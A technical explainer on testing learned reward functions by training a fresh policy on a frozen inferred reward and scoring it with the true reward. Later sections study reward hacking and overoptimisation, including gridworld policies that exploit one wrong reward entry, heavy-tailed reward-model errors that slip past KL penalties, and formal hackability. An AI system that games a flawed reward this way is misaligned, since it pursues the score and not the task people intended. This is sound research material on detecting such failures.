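# Testing an inferred reward by training a new policy on it and scoring that policy on the true reward

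## Reward functions, inferred rewards and the policies trained on them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function assigns a number to each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward function, but nobody knows how to write a good reward function for cleaning a table or answering a question helpfully. Reward learning methods instead infer the function from people's demonstrations of the task, choices between pairs of attempts, or ratings.

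An inferred reward may be wrong. To test it, an experimenter freezes it, trains a new policy on it, and scores that policy with the true reward, $R$, a separate function that represents what people actually wanted. The true reward defines success in the experiment and may generate the feedback given to the reward learner, but the experimenter never uses it to train the policy under test. The inferred reward, $\hat{R}$, is the function the learner fits to the feedback; researchers who work on language models usually call it a reward model.

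### A small gridworld

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left cell of a three-by-three grid, with a goal in the top-right cell. Each cell is a *state*. The agent has four *actions* (up, down, left and right), and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Each step is a *transition* $(s, a, s')$, which consists of the current state, the action and the next state. The true reward is 1 for the transition into the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other transition. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from following the policy.

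A *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The *return* of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

$$G_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a route of four moves to the goal earns $0.9^3 = 0.729$, because the first move is not discounted. A route with a two-move detour earns $0.9^5 = 0.590$. An *optimal* policy is any policy with the highest possible return. Many policies are optimal here, because six four-move routes tie.

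### Inferring a reward from people

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as finding the reward that best explains a set of trajectories demonstrated by an expert, given the environment without its reward function. For example, if someone steers the agent to the top-right cell of a grid five times, the learner has to find a reward under which going there makes sense.

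*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes a common approach, maximum likelihood. In a deterministic environment, and ignoring discounting, the method assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. One extra unit of reward then makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and the learner adjusts $\hat{R}$ to make the expert's trajectories as probable as possible. Calculating the actual probability of a trajectory requires a sum over every trajectory the agent could follow, which is infeasible in a large environment. Adversarial methods avoid this sum by training a policy at the same time as the reward. In each round, the policy produces trajectories, a classifier learns to distinguish them from the expert's, the learner derives an updated reward from the classifier, and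 the policy trains on that reward.

Comparisons ask less of people, who only have to recognise good behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. To get from choices to a reward they used the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If $\hat{R}(A)$ and $\hat{R}(B)$ are the inferred rewards summed over clips $A$ and $B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

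$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(A)}}{e^{\hat{R}(A)} + e^{\hat{R}(B)}}$$

Suppose clip $A$ shows the agent entering the goal, clip $B$ shows it wandering, and the current $\hat{R}$ gives them totals of 1 and 0. The formula predicts that people will choose $A$ with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. The training penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, if a contractor chooses $A$, and $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, if the contractor chooses $B$. The learner adjusts $\hat{R}$ to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since only the difference between two players' ratings matters for predicting who wins. They also allowed for a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

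This method also trains a policy while it fits the reward. The policy learns from the current $\hat{R}$, and the next batch of comparisons uses clips of its behaviour.

### Why the data do not fix a single reward

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal. Arora and Doshi credit this observation to Ng and Russell. The zero reward is useless, but many other rewards work well despite looking nothing like the true reward.

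Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Potential shaping also preserves the ranking, though less obviously. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each transition from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$, called the potential, is any function of the state that is 0 where the episode ends. In the gridworld, $\Phi$ could be minus the number of moves still needed to reach the goal. The rewards along a four-move route would then be as follows:

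| Moves still needed, before → after | Discount | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 3 → 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 → 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 → 0 | 0.729 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Return | | 0.729 | 4.729 |

The shaped reward pays at every step where the true reward pays once. Yet the return has gone up by exactly 4, and it goes up by 4 for the route with the detour as well, from 0.590 to 4.590. What one step adds to the potential the next step takes away, until only the potential of the starting cell is left, and no choice of route can change that. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, accordingly call two rewards *equivalent* when scaling and shaping turn one into the other:

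$$\text{second reward} = c \times \text{first reward} + \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] \quad \text{on every transition, with } c > 0$$

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies wherever the agent starts and however the environment responds to its moves.

How much of this ambiguity remains depends on the feedback. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analysed the limit of infinite data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Demonstrations from an expert who takes every optimal action cannot distinguish between rewards with the same optimal actions. Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories leave at least three changes to the reward undetected: multiplying it by a positive constant, adding potential-based shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and changing it on transitions that the agent can never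 reach.

People's mistakes in comparing clips help show how large the difference in reward is. If people always chose the better clip, a difference of 1 and a difference of 3 would produce identical data. Under Bradley–Terry, they choose the better clip 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of every length would determine the reward on all possible transitions. They add that this relies heavily on people making errors exactly as the formula assumes, and on unlimited data. Real experiments fall well short of that. When both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the comparison. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also treated the scale of their rewards as arbitrary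 and repeatedly reset it to suit their training algorithm.

Most of the ambiguity in Skalse and colleagues' catalogue does no harm if the aim is an optimal policy in the same environment, because every reward that fits the data leads to one. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they only rank outcomes, and a ranking doesn't determine whether a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is better than a guaranteed middling one. The bigger practical worry is that data are finite, while a neural network outputs a reward for every transition, including those that no demonstration or comparison covered.

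A single wrong entry in an inferred reward can be enough to make a policy trained on it fail. The gridworld has eight cells besides the goal and four actions in each, so its reward has 32 entries. Suppose $\hat{R}$ matches $R$ on 31 of them but gives 0.2 instead of 0 for pressing down against the wall in the bottom-right corner. An agent that walks to that corner and presses down forever gets a discounted return of 1.62 under $\hat{R}$, more than twice the 0.729 for reaching the goal, but its true return is 0.

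Comparing the values of $\hat{R}$ with those of $R$ is therefore a poor way to judge $\hat{R}$. The shaped reward works perfectly for training a policy even though it differs from $R$ on every row of the table, and the other reward is useless for training despite being 97% correct. Arora and Doshi reach the same view in their survey. They also reject comparing policies action by action, since a single wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. They instead compare the values of the two policies, both measured under the true reward, and call the difference the *inverse learning error*.

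### Two ways of optimising against a reward

In the gridworld, a computer can solve for the best policy exactly. Elsewhere, experimenters have to search for a good one, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the two usual methods for language models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to favour answers that scored well, over many rounds. In best-of-n, the model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the output, with no change to the model's parameters. A larger $n$ optimizes the output more strongly for the reward model's score.

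Comparing the two requires a common measure of how far each has moved the policy from where it began. Researchers use the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the average, over answers $y$ drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable $y$ is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$. A policy that has not changed scores 0. If the starting model gave a certain answer one time in ten and the optimised model always gives it, the divergence is $\ln 10$, about 2.3 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). Researchers still use the divergence to gauge optimisation effort, for instance in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). It measures how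 much behaviour has changed, but not whether the change was for the better.

### Sampler, relearner and the gaps between them

The *sampler*, known as the generator in adversarial methods, is the policy that trains while the reward is still being learned. A *relearner* is a newly initialised policy that trains on $\hat{R}$ after the experimenter has frozen $\hat{R}$. Training a relearner is called *reoptimisation*. The terms "sampler" and "relearner" come from *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023).

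The cleanest measure of what a policy $\pi$ has lost is its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible policy under the true reward:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} G_R(\pi') - G_R(\pi)$$

Outside toy problems nobody can compute the maximum. Experimenters put a trained policy in its place. Write $\pi_R$ for a policy trained on the true reward, $\pi_{\hat{R}}$ for a relearner trained on the inferred reward with the same algorithm and budget, and $\pi_S$ for the sampler. Then

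$$\text{Reoptimisation gap} = G_R(\pi_R) - G_R(\pi_{\hat{R}})$$

$$\text{Sampler–relearner gap} = G_R(\pi_S) - G_R(\pi_{\hat{R}})$$

In the earlier example of the reward with one bad entry, the sampler could have gone up the left side of the grid, never found the corner, and settled on the six-move route, which has a true return of 0.590. A relearner that does find the corner earns 0, and a policy trained on $R$ earns 0.729. The sampler–relearner gap would then be 0.590, and the reoptimisation gap would be 0.729, which in this case equals the relearner's regret.

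Either gap can be negative, unlike regret. A shaped reward can make a task easier to learn, so a policy trained on an inferred reward may outscore one trained only on the sparse true reward. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar effect in policies trained alongside the reward. On some tasks, policies trained from human feedback did better than those trained on the true reward, which the researchers suggest was due to better shaping.

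Papers use different names for this test. Gleave and colleagues call it the "rollout method", where a rollout is a recorded run of a policy. McKinney and colleagues use "relearning" and call for "retraining-based evaluations", and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses "retraining". In 2017, Fu and colleagues used a learned reward to "reoptimize a new policy". *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives no name, only a formula for the average true return over all policies that are optimal for the inferred reward. "Reoptimisation gap" is a convenient label for the measured shortfall, not an established term.

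McKinney and colleagues grant that someone who only needs passable behaviour in the training environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward. But they argue that people often want the reward itself, say to train a different architecture or to use a stronger algorithm later, and that a method whose reward cannot train a second policy has learned a policy but not a reward in any useful sense. The sampler's score doesn't show whether the reward can be reused this way, because the sampler learned from a succession of rewards that were corrected during training. A relearner trains only on the last of these rewards, which is frozen, so its true return shows whether that reward alone produces the intended behaviour.

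## How the evaluation is run, step by step

Researchers run this test on tasks whose true reward they already know, even though reward learning is meant for tasks whose reward nobody can write down. Without a known reward, they could not score the new policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught a simulated car five driving styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. One author demonstrated each style for two minutes, and the learned policies recognisably imitated all five. But nobody had specified a true reward for any style, so Abbeel and Ng compared driving habits instead of reporting a score. In the crashing style, the collision measure was 0.117 for the human driver and 0.133 for the learned policy, which also spent less time in the middle lane. These numbers don't show which of the two drove better by the demonstrator's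 own standard.

A known reward can also generate the feedback. Ibarz and colleagues chose Atari games partly because the game score is a well-specified reward, and in most of their experiments a program that consulted the score replaced the human annotator. This allowed many more runs and made failures easier to explain. With a program labelling the clips, they saw two possible causes of a low score: the reward model fits the labels badly, or the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. Human annotators add two more, because they make mistakes and may want something other than $R$. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, the annotators penalised the character's death, although the game score does not.

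The drawback is that a good score supports the learning method, but only indirectly supports any reward later inferred with it for a real task. The known rewards also tend to be simple. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, is essentially a linear function of what the agent observes and does. As a compromise for benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest inferring a reward from a very large set of human data, then treating it as the true reward when testing methods that get less or different data. Language-model researchers do something similar with a *gold reward model*, a large fixed reward model that serves as $R$.

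### The procedure

The reward learner should get information about $R$ only from the feedback in step 3, and the relearner should get it only from the frozen $\hat{R}$.

1. Choose a task with a known $R$. The experimenter may use $R$ freely here, for instance to check that the training algorithm can solve the task when it trains on $R$ itself. This is also the time to fix the training budget and the number of runs, before any results can influence them.
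2. Hide $R$ from the learner, along with any trace of it in what the agent observes. Atari games print the score on the screen, so Ibarz and colleagues covered it with a black background. They also withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of an episode.
3. Generate feedback from $R$. For demonstrations, train an expert on $R$ and record its states and actions, but not its rewards. For comparisons, add up $R$ over each of two clips and draw the preferred clip from the Bradley–Terry formula, as McKinney and colleagues did. The learner may see which clip won, but not the two totals.
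4. Fit $\hat{R}$ to the feedback. The learner may set some feedback aside to help choose settings such as the size of the network. It may not use values of $R$ or the true return of any policy. If the method trains a sampler, steps 3 and 4 alternate, and the sampler trains only on the current $\hat{R}$.
5. Freeze $\hat{R}$. From here on the learner gets no more feedback, even if the new policy starts doing something that an annotator would immediately mark down.
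6. Initialise a new policy with random weights or, in language-model work, with a fresh copy of the starting model. The sampler's weights, its stored experience and the demonstrations all carry information about $R$, so the relearner should get none of them.
7. Train the new policy on $\hat{R}$ for the fixed budget. The experimenter may record the true return along the way but may not use it to adjust settings or to stop at a good moment.
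8. Run the finished policy and score its rollouts with $R$. Nothing learned from this score may go back into the policy or into $\hat{R}$.
9. Repeat with new reward fits, and with several random seeds for each fit. A low score can come from an unlucky fit or an unlucky training run, and a single run can't tell them apart. McKinney and colleagues fitted ten rewards per setting in HalfCheetah and trained five relearners on each.

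In a small gridworld, an exact calculation of the best policy under $\hat{R}$ can replace steps 6 and 7.

The rule against using true returns is the easiest to break, because choosing between finished rewards can break it too. For their frozen-reward test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run on each game. This choice favours the reward, and the result describes the best of several fits rather than a typical one.

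Freezing also takes some thought with adversarial methods. In Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the signal that trains the sampler $\pi_S$ works out to

$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) - \ln \pi_S(a \mid s)$$

where $g$ and $h$ are two learned functions of the state. The last term depends on the sampler's current policy, so it can't be part of a reward meant for a different policy. The two terms in $h$ have the form of potential shaping, and Fu and colleagues included them to soak up any shaping that would otherwise end up in $g$. That leaves $g$ as the reward to pass on. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method, leaves no useful reward at all. Once its policy matches the expert, the ideal classifier gives 0.5 for every state and action, which tells a new policy nothing.

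### Making the score readable

Suppose a relearner gets a true return of 70. Whether that is good depends on what other policies get in the same environment. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Policy | True return | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 10 | 0 |
| Trained on a constant reward | 25 | 0.15 |
| Direct imitation of the demonstrator | 60 | 0.5 |
| Relearner, trained on $\hat{R}$ | 70 | 0.6 |
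| Demonstrator | 100 | 0.9 |
| Trained on $R$ with the same algorithm | 110 | 1 |

The reoptimisation gap is $110 - 70 = 40$. The normalised score puts the random policy at 0 and the policy trained on $R$ at 1:

$$\frac{G_R(\pi_{\hat{R}}) - G_R(\pi_{\text{random}})}{G_R(\pi_R) - G_R(\pi_{\text{random}})} = \frac{70 - 10}{110 - 10} = 0.6$$

Simply dividing 70 by 110 would give 0.64, but that figure depends on where the task's designer happened to put zero. Adding 100 to every return would raise it to 0.81 and leave the normalised score at 0.6. With negative returns the plain ratio is worse than useless. In Fu and colleagues' tests on Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pole upright, a random policy scored −654.5, the expert −179.6 and the policy trained by AIRL −204.7. That last score looks terrible until it is normalised, when it comes to 0.95. (The policy in question was a sampler,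 but the arithmetic is the same for a relearner.)

The policy trained on the true reward $R$ has to use the same algorithm and budget as the relearner, since otherwise a weak algorithm would make the inferred reward look worse. When the feedback consists of demonstrations, the demonstrator's score is a second reference point, which shows whether the relearner performs as well as the demonstrator. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrator was a policy trained on $R$, so the two reference points are nearly the same.

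Direct imitation copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. If it had also scored 70, the inferred reward would have added nothing in this environment, though it might still be useful in another. Abbeel and Ng's simplest imitator repeated the expert's action in states where it had seen the expert act, and acted at random in all others. A policy trained on a constant reward gets no information about the task, so any score above the random policy's comes from the environment and the training algorithm.

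Not all published scores use this scale. Ibarz and colleagues also assign 0 to a random policy's return, but they assign 1 to the best return that any of their own setups reached on each game. This works for comparing their setups, but a score of 1 doesn't mean that the learned reward was as good as the true reward.

### Variants of the test

The basic version trains the relearner in the environment where the reward was learned, to test whether $\hat{R}$ alone can reproduce the intended behaviour. It is the natural version to run first because only the policy changes. A wrong reward can still pass this test. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the inferred reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent that can reach A goes there under either ranking, but if A later becomes unreachable, an agent following the inferred reward goes to C, the worst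 of the three.

Changing the environment's dynamics, meaning what each action leads to, can expose such errors, but it can also break a reward that was good for its original environment. Suppose a learner in the three-by-three gridworld has inferred the shaped reward as a function of the state and action alone. This is enough in the original grid, because each action in a given cell always leads to the same place. Pressing up in the starting cell earns 1.3 because it brings the agent one move closer to the goal. If a wall is then added above the starting cell, pressing up no longer moves the agent but still earns 1.3 every time. Doing so forever gives a discounted return of 13, while going round the wall to the goal gives 4.729. A relearner in the new grid would therefore maximize the inferred reward by pushing against the wall forever, for a true return of 0.

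Fu and colleagues avoid this by making the reward depend only on the current state. A shaping bonus depends on where the agent goes next, so a function of the current state can contain one only if all the states the agent could reach in one step have the same potential. If this condition links all the states in the environment, the potential must be the same everywhere, leaving no shaping. They prove that in such an environment, when $R$ also depends only on the state, a state-only $\hat{R}$ that produces an optimal policy equals $R$ up to a constant, and so works under any dynamics. The proof doesn't cover a true reward that depends on actions, such as one that penalizes fuel use.

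"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) reports this test on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall blocked one side during reward learning and the other side during the test. Only the state-only AIRL reward reliably got a new policy to the goal. The other learned rewards encouraged the old, now-blocked route. In the second task, AIRL learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, and the ant's two front legs were then disabled and shrunk. Under a new policy trained on the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the reoptimisation gap was about 185. The policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −58.8 when transferred directly. Despite its large gap, the AIRL reward did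 better than the other methods in the comparison, none of which moved the ant forwards.

Switching to a different training algorithm or network architecture checks whether the reward works only with the kind of agent it was learned with. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how well state-only rewards work with different policy-training algorithms. The policy trained on $R$ must also be trained with the new algorithm, or the gap will reflect both the quality of the reward and the difference between the algorithms.

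Training the new policy for longer can reveal errors in the inferred reward that a policy takes a while to find. The policy may score well on the true reward after a million steps and badly after ten million, so a test that stops at a million steps is evidence only about uses of the inferred reward that also stop training there.

Finally, instead of training a new policy, the experimenter can freeze $\hat{R}$ and continue training the sampler. This tests whether the final reward can sustain existing good behaviour, which is easier than producing it from scratch. If the sampler still performs well but a newly initialised policy fails, the reward probably gives poor guidance in the states an untrained policy visits. If the sampler also gets worse, the earlier corrections to the reward had probably kept its behaviour good.

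### How the test developed

Gleave and colleagues trace the practice of judging a reward by the policy it produces to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the earliest work in that field. Ng and Russell dealt with small problems, including a five-by-five grid that an agent crosses from corner to corner. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so they favoured those under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most.

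Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can get close to the expert's true return without knowing the true reward. They describe each state by a list of features, such as whether the car is in the left lane, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features. A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals, so a policy that nearly matches the expert's totals has nearly the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. The algorithm finds weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is small. They stress that the final weights need not be the true ones.

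Abbeel and Ng's gridworld experiments had a known reward, $R$. The grid was 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, and a few randomly chosen regions carried a reward. They plotted the true return of the best policy in the collection as a fraction of the expert's. Picking the best policy this way uses $R$, and the collection comes from a series of rewards, so this test is more lenient than training one new policy on one frozen reward.

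The term *expected value difference* appears in Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), for the score

$$\text{EVD}(\hat{R}) = G_R(\pi^*_R) - G_R(\pi^*_{\hat{R}})$$

where $\pi^*_R$ and $\pi^*_{\hat{R}}$ are optimal policies for the true and inferred rewards. This is the regret of the policy that is optimal for $\hat{R}$, and the reoptimisation gap is its counterpart for trained policies.

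Levine and colleagues computed the score both in the environment where they had learned the reward and in four new ones. In their main test, coloured objects were scattered over a 32-by-32 grid, and the true reward depended on the distance to objects of two of the colours. Moving the objects exposed any learned reward that depended on particular places or irrelevant colours. The same researchers had done something similar in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), where they showed learned driving policies on a stretch of highway not used for training. In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (2016), Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr learned a reward from an expert's scores for whole trajectories and transferred it to another agent in a new environment. Fu and colleagues then extended transfer tests to continuous control with neural networks.

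In preference learning, Christiano and colleagues scored the policies they had trained alongside the reward, on tasks that included Atari games. Ibarz and colleagues mostly did the same on nine Atari games, but they also froze the finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch, for the same 50 million steps as the original agents. McKinney and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about this kind of retraining, note that the Atari experiment was covered in half a page.

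## Why strong optimisation finds the errors in a learned reward

An inferred reward can predict held-out comparisons well and still produce a bad policy when a new policy is trained on it. Held-out comparisons show the same kind of behaviour as the data used to fit the reward. An optimiser searches for whatever behaviour scores highest under $\hat{R}$, and a behaviour can score highly because it is good or because $\hat{R}$ overestimates its true reward.

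Strong optimisation selects behaviour that $\hat{R}$ overrates in two ways. One is selection on noise, in which the top-scoring candidate out of many tends to have a score that is too high by chance, even if every candidate resembles the data. The other is distribution shift, in which training moves the policy to transitions or answers that the data barely covered, where $\hat{R}$ may be wrong by any amount.

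### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

In one example, best-of-n chooses from 100 answers. The true value $V$ of each answer follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The inferred score is $U = V + X$, where the error $X$ is also standard normal and independent of $V$.

1. Variances of independent quantities add, so $U$ has variance 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$.
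2. The largest of 100 independent standard normal draws is 2.508 on average, so the winner's expected score is $1.414 \times 2.508 \approx 3.55$.
3. $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution and enter $U$ in the same way. Given the value of $U$, they therefore have the same expected value, and since they add up to $U$, each is half of it. The winner's expected true value is about 1.77.

A reward model without errors would have picked an answer worth 2.51 on average, so the noise costs 0.73. The same steps work for other numbers of candidates:

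| Candidates | Winner's inferred score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As optimisation gets stronger, the score overstates the winner's true value by a growing amount, but the true value keeps rising. Larger errors slow the rise without reversing it. For normal distributions, the true value's share of the winning score is the variance of $V$ divided by the variance of $U$. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, the winner out of 100 would score 7.93 and have a true value of 0.79. Independent normal noise makes optimisation less effective and inflates scores, but it can't explain why further optimisation would do harm.

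### Errors with heavy tails

The calculation changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ of at least 1. An answer that scores 20 could combine a true value of 10 with an error of 10, but true values are normally distributed, so one near 10 is about $10^{22}$ times less likely than one near 0. An error above 20 has a 1 in 8,000 chance. Almost every answer that scores 20 therefore has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

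Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out the consequences. They use the standard definition of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

In one of their models, an optimiser keeps only answers that score above a threshold, and the threshold rises without limit. The expected true value of the surviving answers then falls back to the average for all answers if the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent, $V$ has a finite mean, and the tail of $X$ is slightly more regular than the definition requires and sufficiently heavier than that of $V$. The proof divides the values of $V$ into ranges. Extreme values are too rare to matter, and over ordinary values the tail of $X$ is so flat that a high score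 gives almost no information about $V$. If instead the tail of $X$ falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually subtract a penalty proportional to the new policy's KL divergence from the starting model, to keep its behaviour close to what the reward model can judge. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, some policy has both an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence.

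With the $1/x^3$ tail, one such policy produces answers that score above 1,000 one time in a hundred instead of one time in a billion, and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its average score rises by about 15, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.15 nats. Another policy produces answers that score above a million one time in 100,000, which also raises the average score by about 15 but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Such a policy answers almost every prompt as the starting model would, so its average true value hardly changes if true values are light-tailed. If scores were standard normal, producing answers above 1,000 one time in a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues note that training might well produce a high-scoring policy outside this family.

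Their tests suggest that current reward models do not have this problem. They scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that the reward model scores too highly. A policy that output the highest-scoring string from this search 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the starting model and raise its average score by less than 0.03. They infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too, although they can't rule out worse strings that their search missed. A bounded reward would remove heavy tails altogether, but bounding can introduce its own errors. Their example is a trading agent with clipped rewards, whose reward would not reflect the full size of very large gains or losses.

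Even when the error is light-tailed, strong optimisation can fail to raise the true value if the error depends on that value. Kwa and colleagues describe a score whose average error is zero at every true value $V$. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for answers with $V$ between −1 and 1, and zero for all other answers. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the mediocre answers in that range, because a very large error is far more likely than an equally large true value. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why the true reward falls in experiments with language models even though the scores look light-tailed. Optimising for a high error may select features of an answer that people dislike.

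### Moving to behaviour that the data barely covered

Distribution shift can occur without random noise. In the gridworld, a single wrong entry was enough to ruin a policy, and the average error can be small despite such an entry if the data rarely cover it. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.9. In its starting state, the agent can press a button, which keeps it in that state and has a true reward of 0, or it can move away and earn up to 1 at every step. Button presses make up 0.1% of the coverage distribution, meaning the transitions on which the learner fitted the reward. The inferred reward is correct except for the button press, where it gives 5.

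The average error over the data is $0.001 \times 5 = 0.005$, so $\hat{R}$ would score very well on any test that uses similar data. But under $\hat{R}$, pressing the button forever has a discounted return of $5/(1-0.9) = 50$, while a policy that never presses it can get at most 10. The optimal policy for $\hat{R}$ therefore stays at the button and has a true return of 0. If leaving leads to a true reward of 1 at every step, this policy's regret is 10, the largest possible in this environment. The same learned reward has an average error of 5 over the transitions that this policy visits, a thousand times its average error over the data.

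If the learner trains on 1,000 independent transitions, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes a button press. A neural network's score for the button is then extrapolated from other transitions.

The construction also works with a score smaller than 5, and in any finite environment with rewards between 0 and 1. For any deterministic policy with high regret, let $q$ be the total data probability of the state–action pairs it visits. If $\hat{R}$ is 1.01 on those pairs and equal to $R$ everywhere else, the bad policy collects 1.01 at every step. Any other policy collects at most 1 on each step outside those pairs, so the bad policy is optimal for $\hat{R}$. The average error is at most $1.01q$.

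Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem, because in a large environment some bad policy almost always has a tiny $q$. If a thousand harmful routines have no transitions in common, at least one of them makes up no more than a thousandth of the data, however the experimenter collects it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) also argues that a low training error does not guarantee low regret. The construction shows that a low average error can't rule out this particular mistake, not that a learner will make it.

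### Why a harmless imperfect reward is so rare

Perhaps a reward could be imperfect in ways that never mislead an optimiser. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call $R$ and $\hat{R}$ *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

$$G_{\hat{R}}(\pi_1) < G_{\hat{R}}(\pi_2) \quad \text{but} \quad G_R(\pi_1) > G_R(\pi_2)$$

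A tie under one reward doesn't count as a disagreement. In the paper's example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If $\hat{R}$ gives reward only for the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which reverses the true order. If $\hat{R}$ gives reward for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never reverses the true order of two sets of rooms.

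This second reward is safe only if the robot never chooses at random. Cleaning the attic and nothing else earns 1 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic 90% of the time, earns 0.9 under $\hat{R}$ and 1.9 under $R$, so it is worse than cleaning only the attic under $\hat{R}$ but better under $R$.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for any environment with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that includes an open set (roughly, a policy together with every small adjustment of its action probabilities). If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

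The proof uses the fact that return is linear in visit counts. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and its return is the sum of each count times the corresponding reward. In the space of visit counts, policies with equal return therefore lie on straight, parallel contours. If the contours of $R$ and $\hat{R}$ cross, a small step in some direction increases return under one reward and decreases it under the other, and an open set allows small steps in every direction. To be unhackable, the two rewards must therefore have parallel contours, with return increasing in the same direction, which means they rank policies identically.

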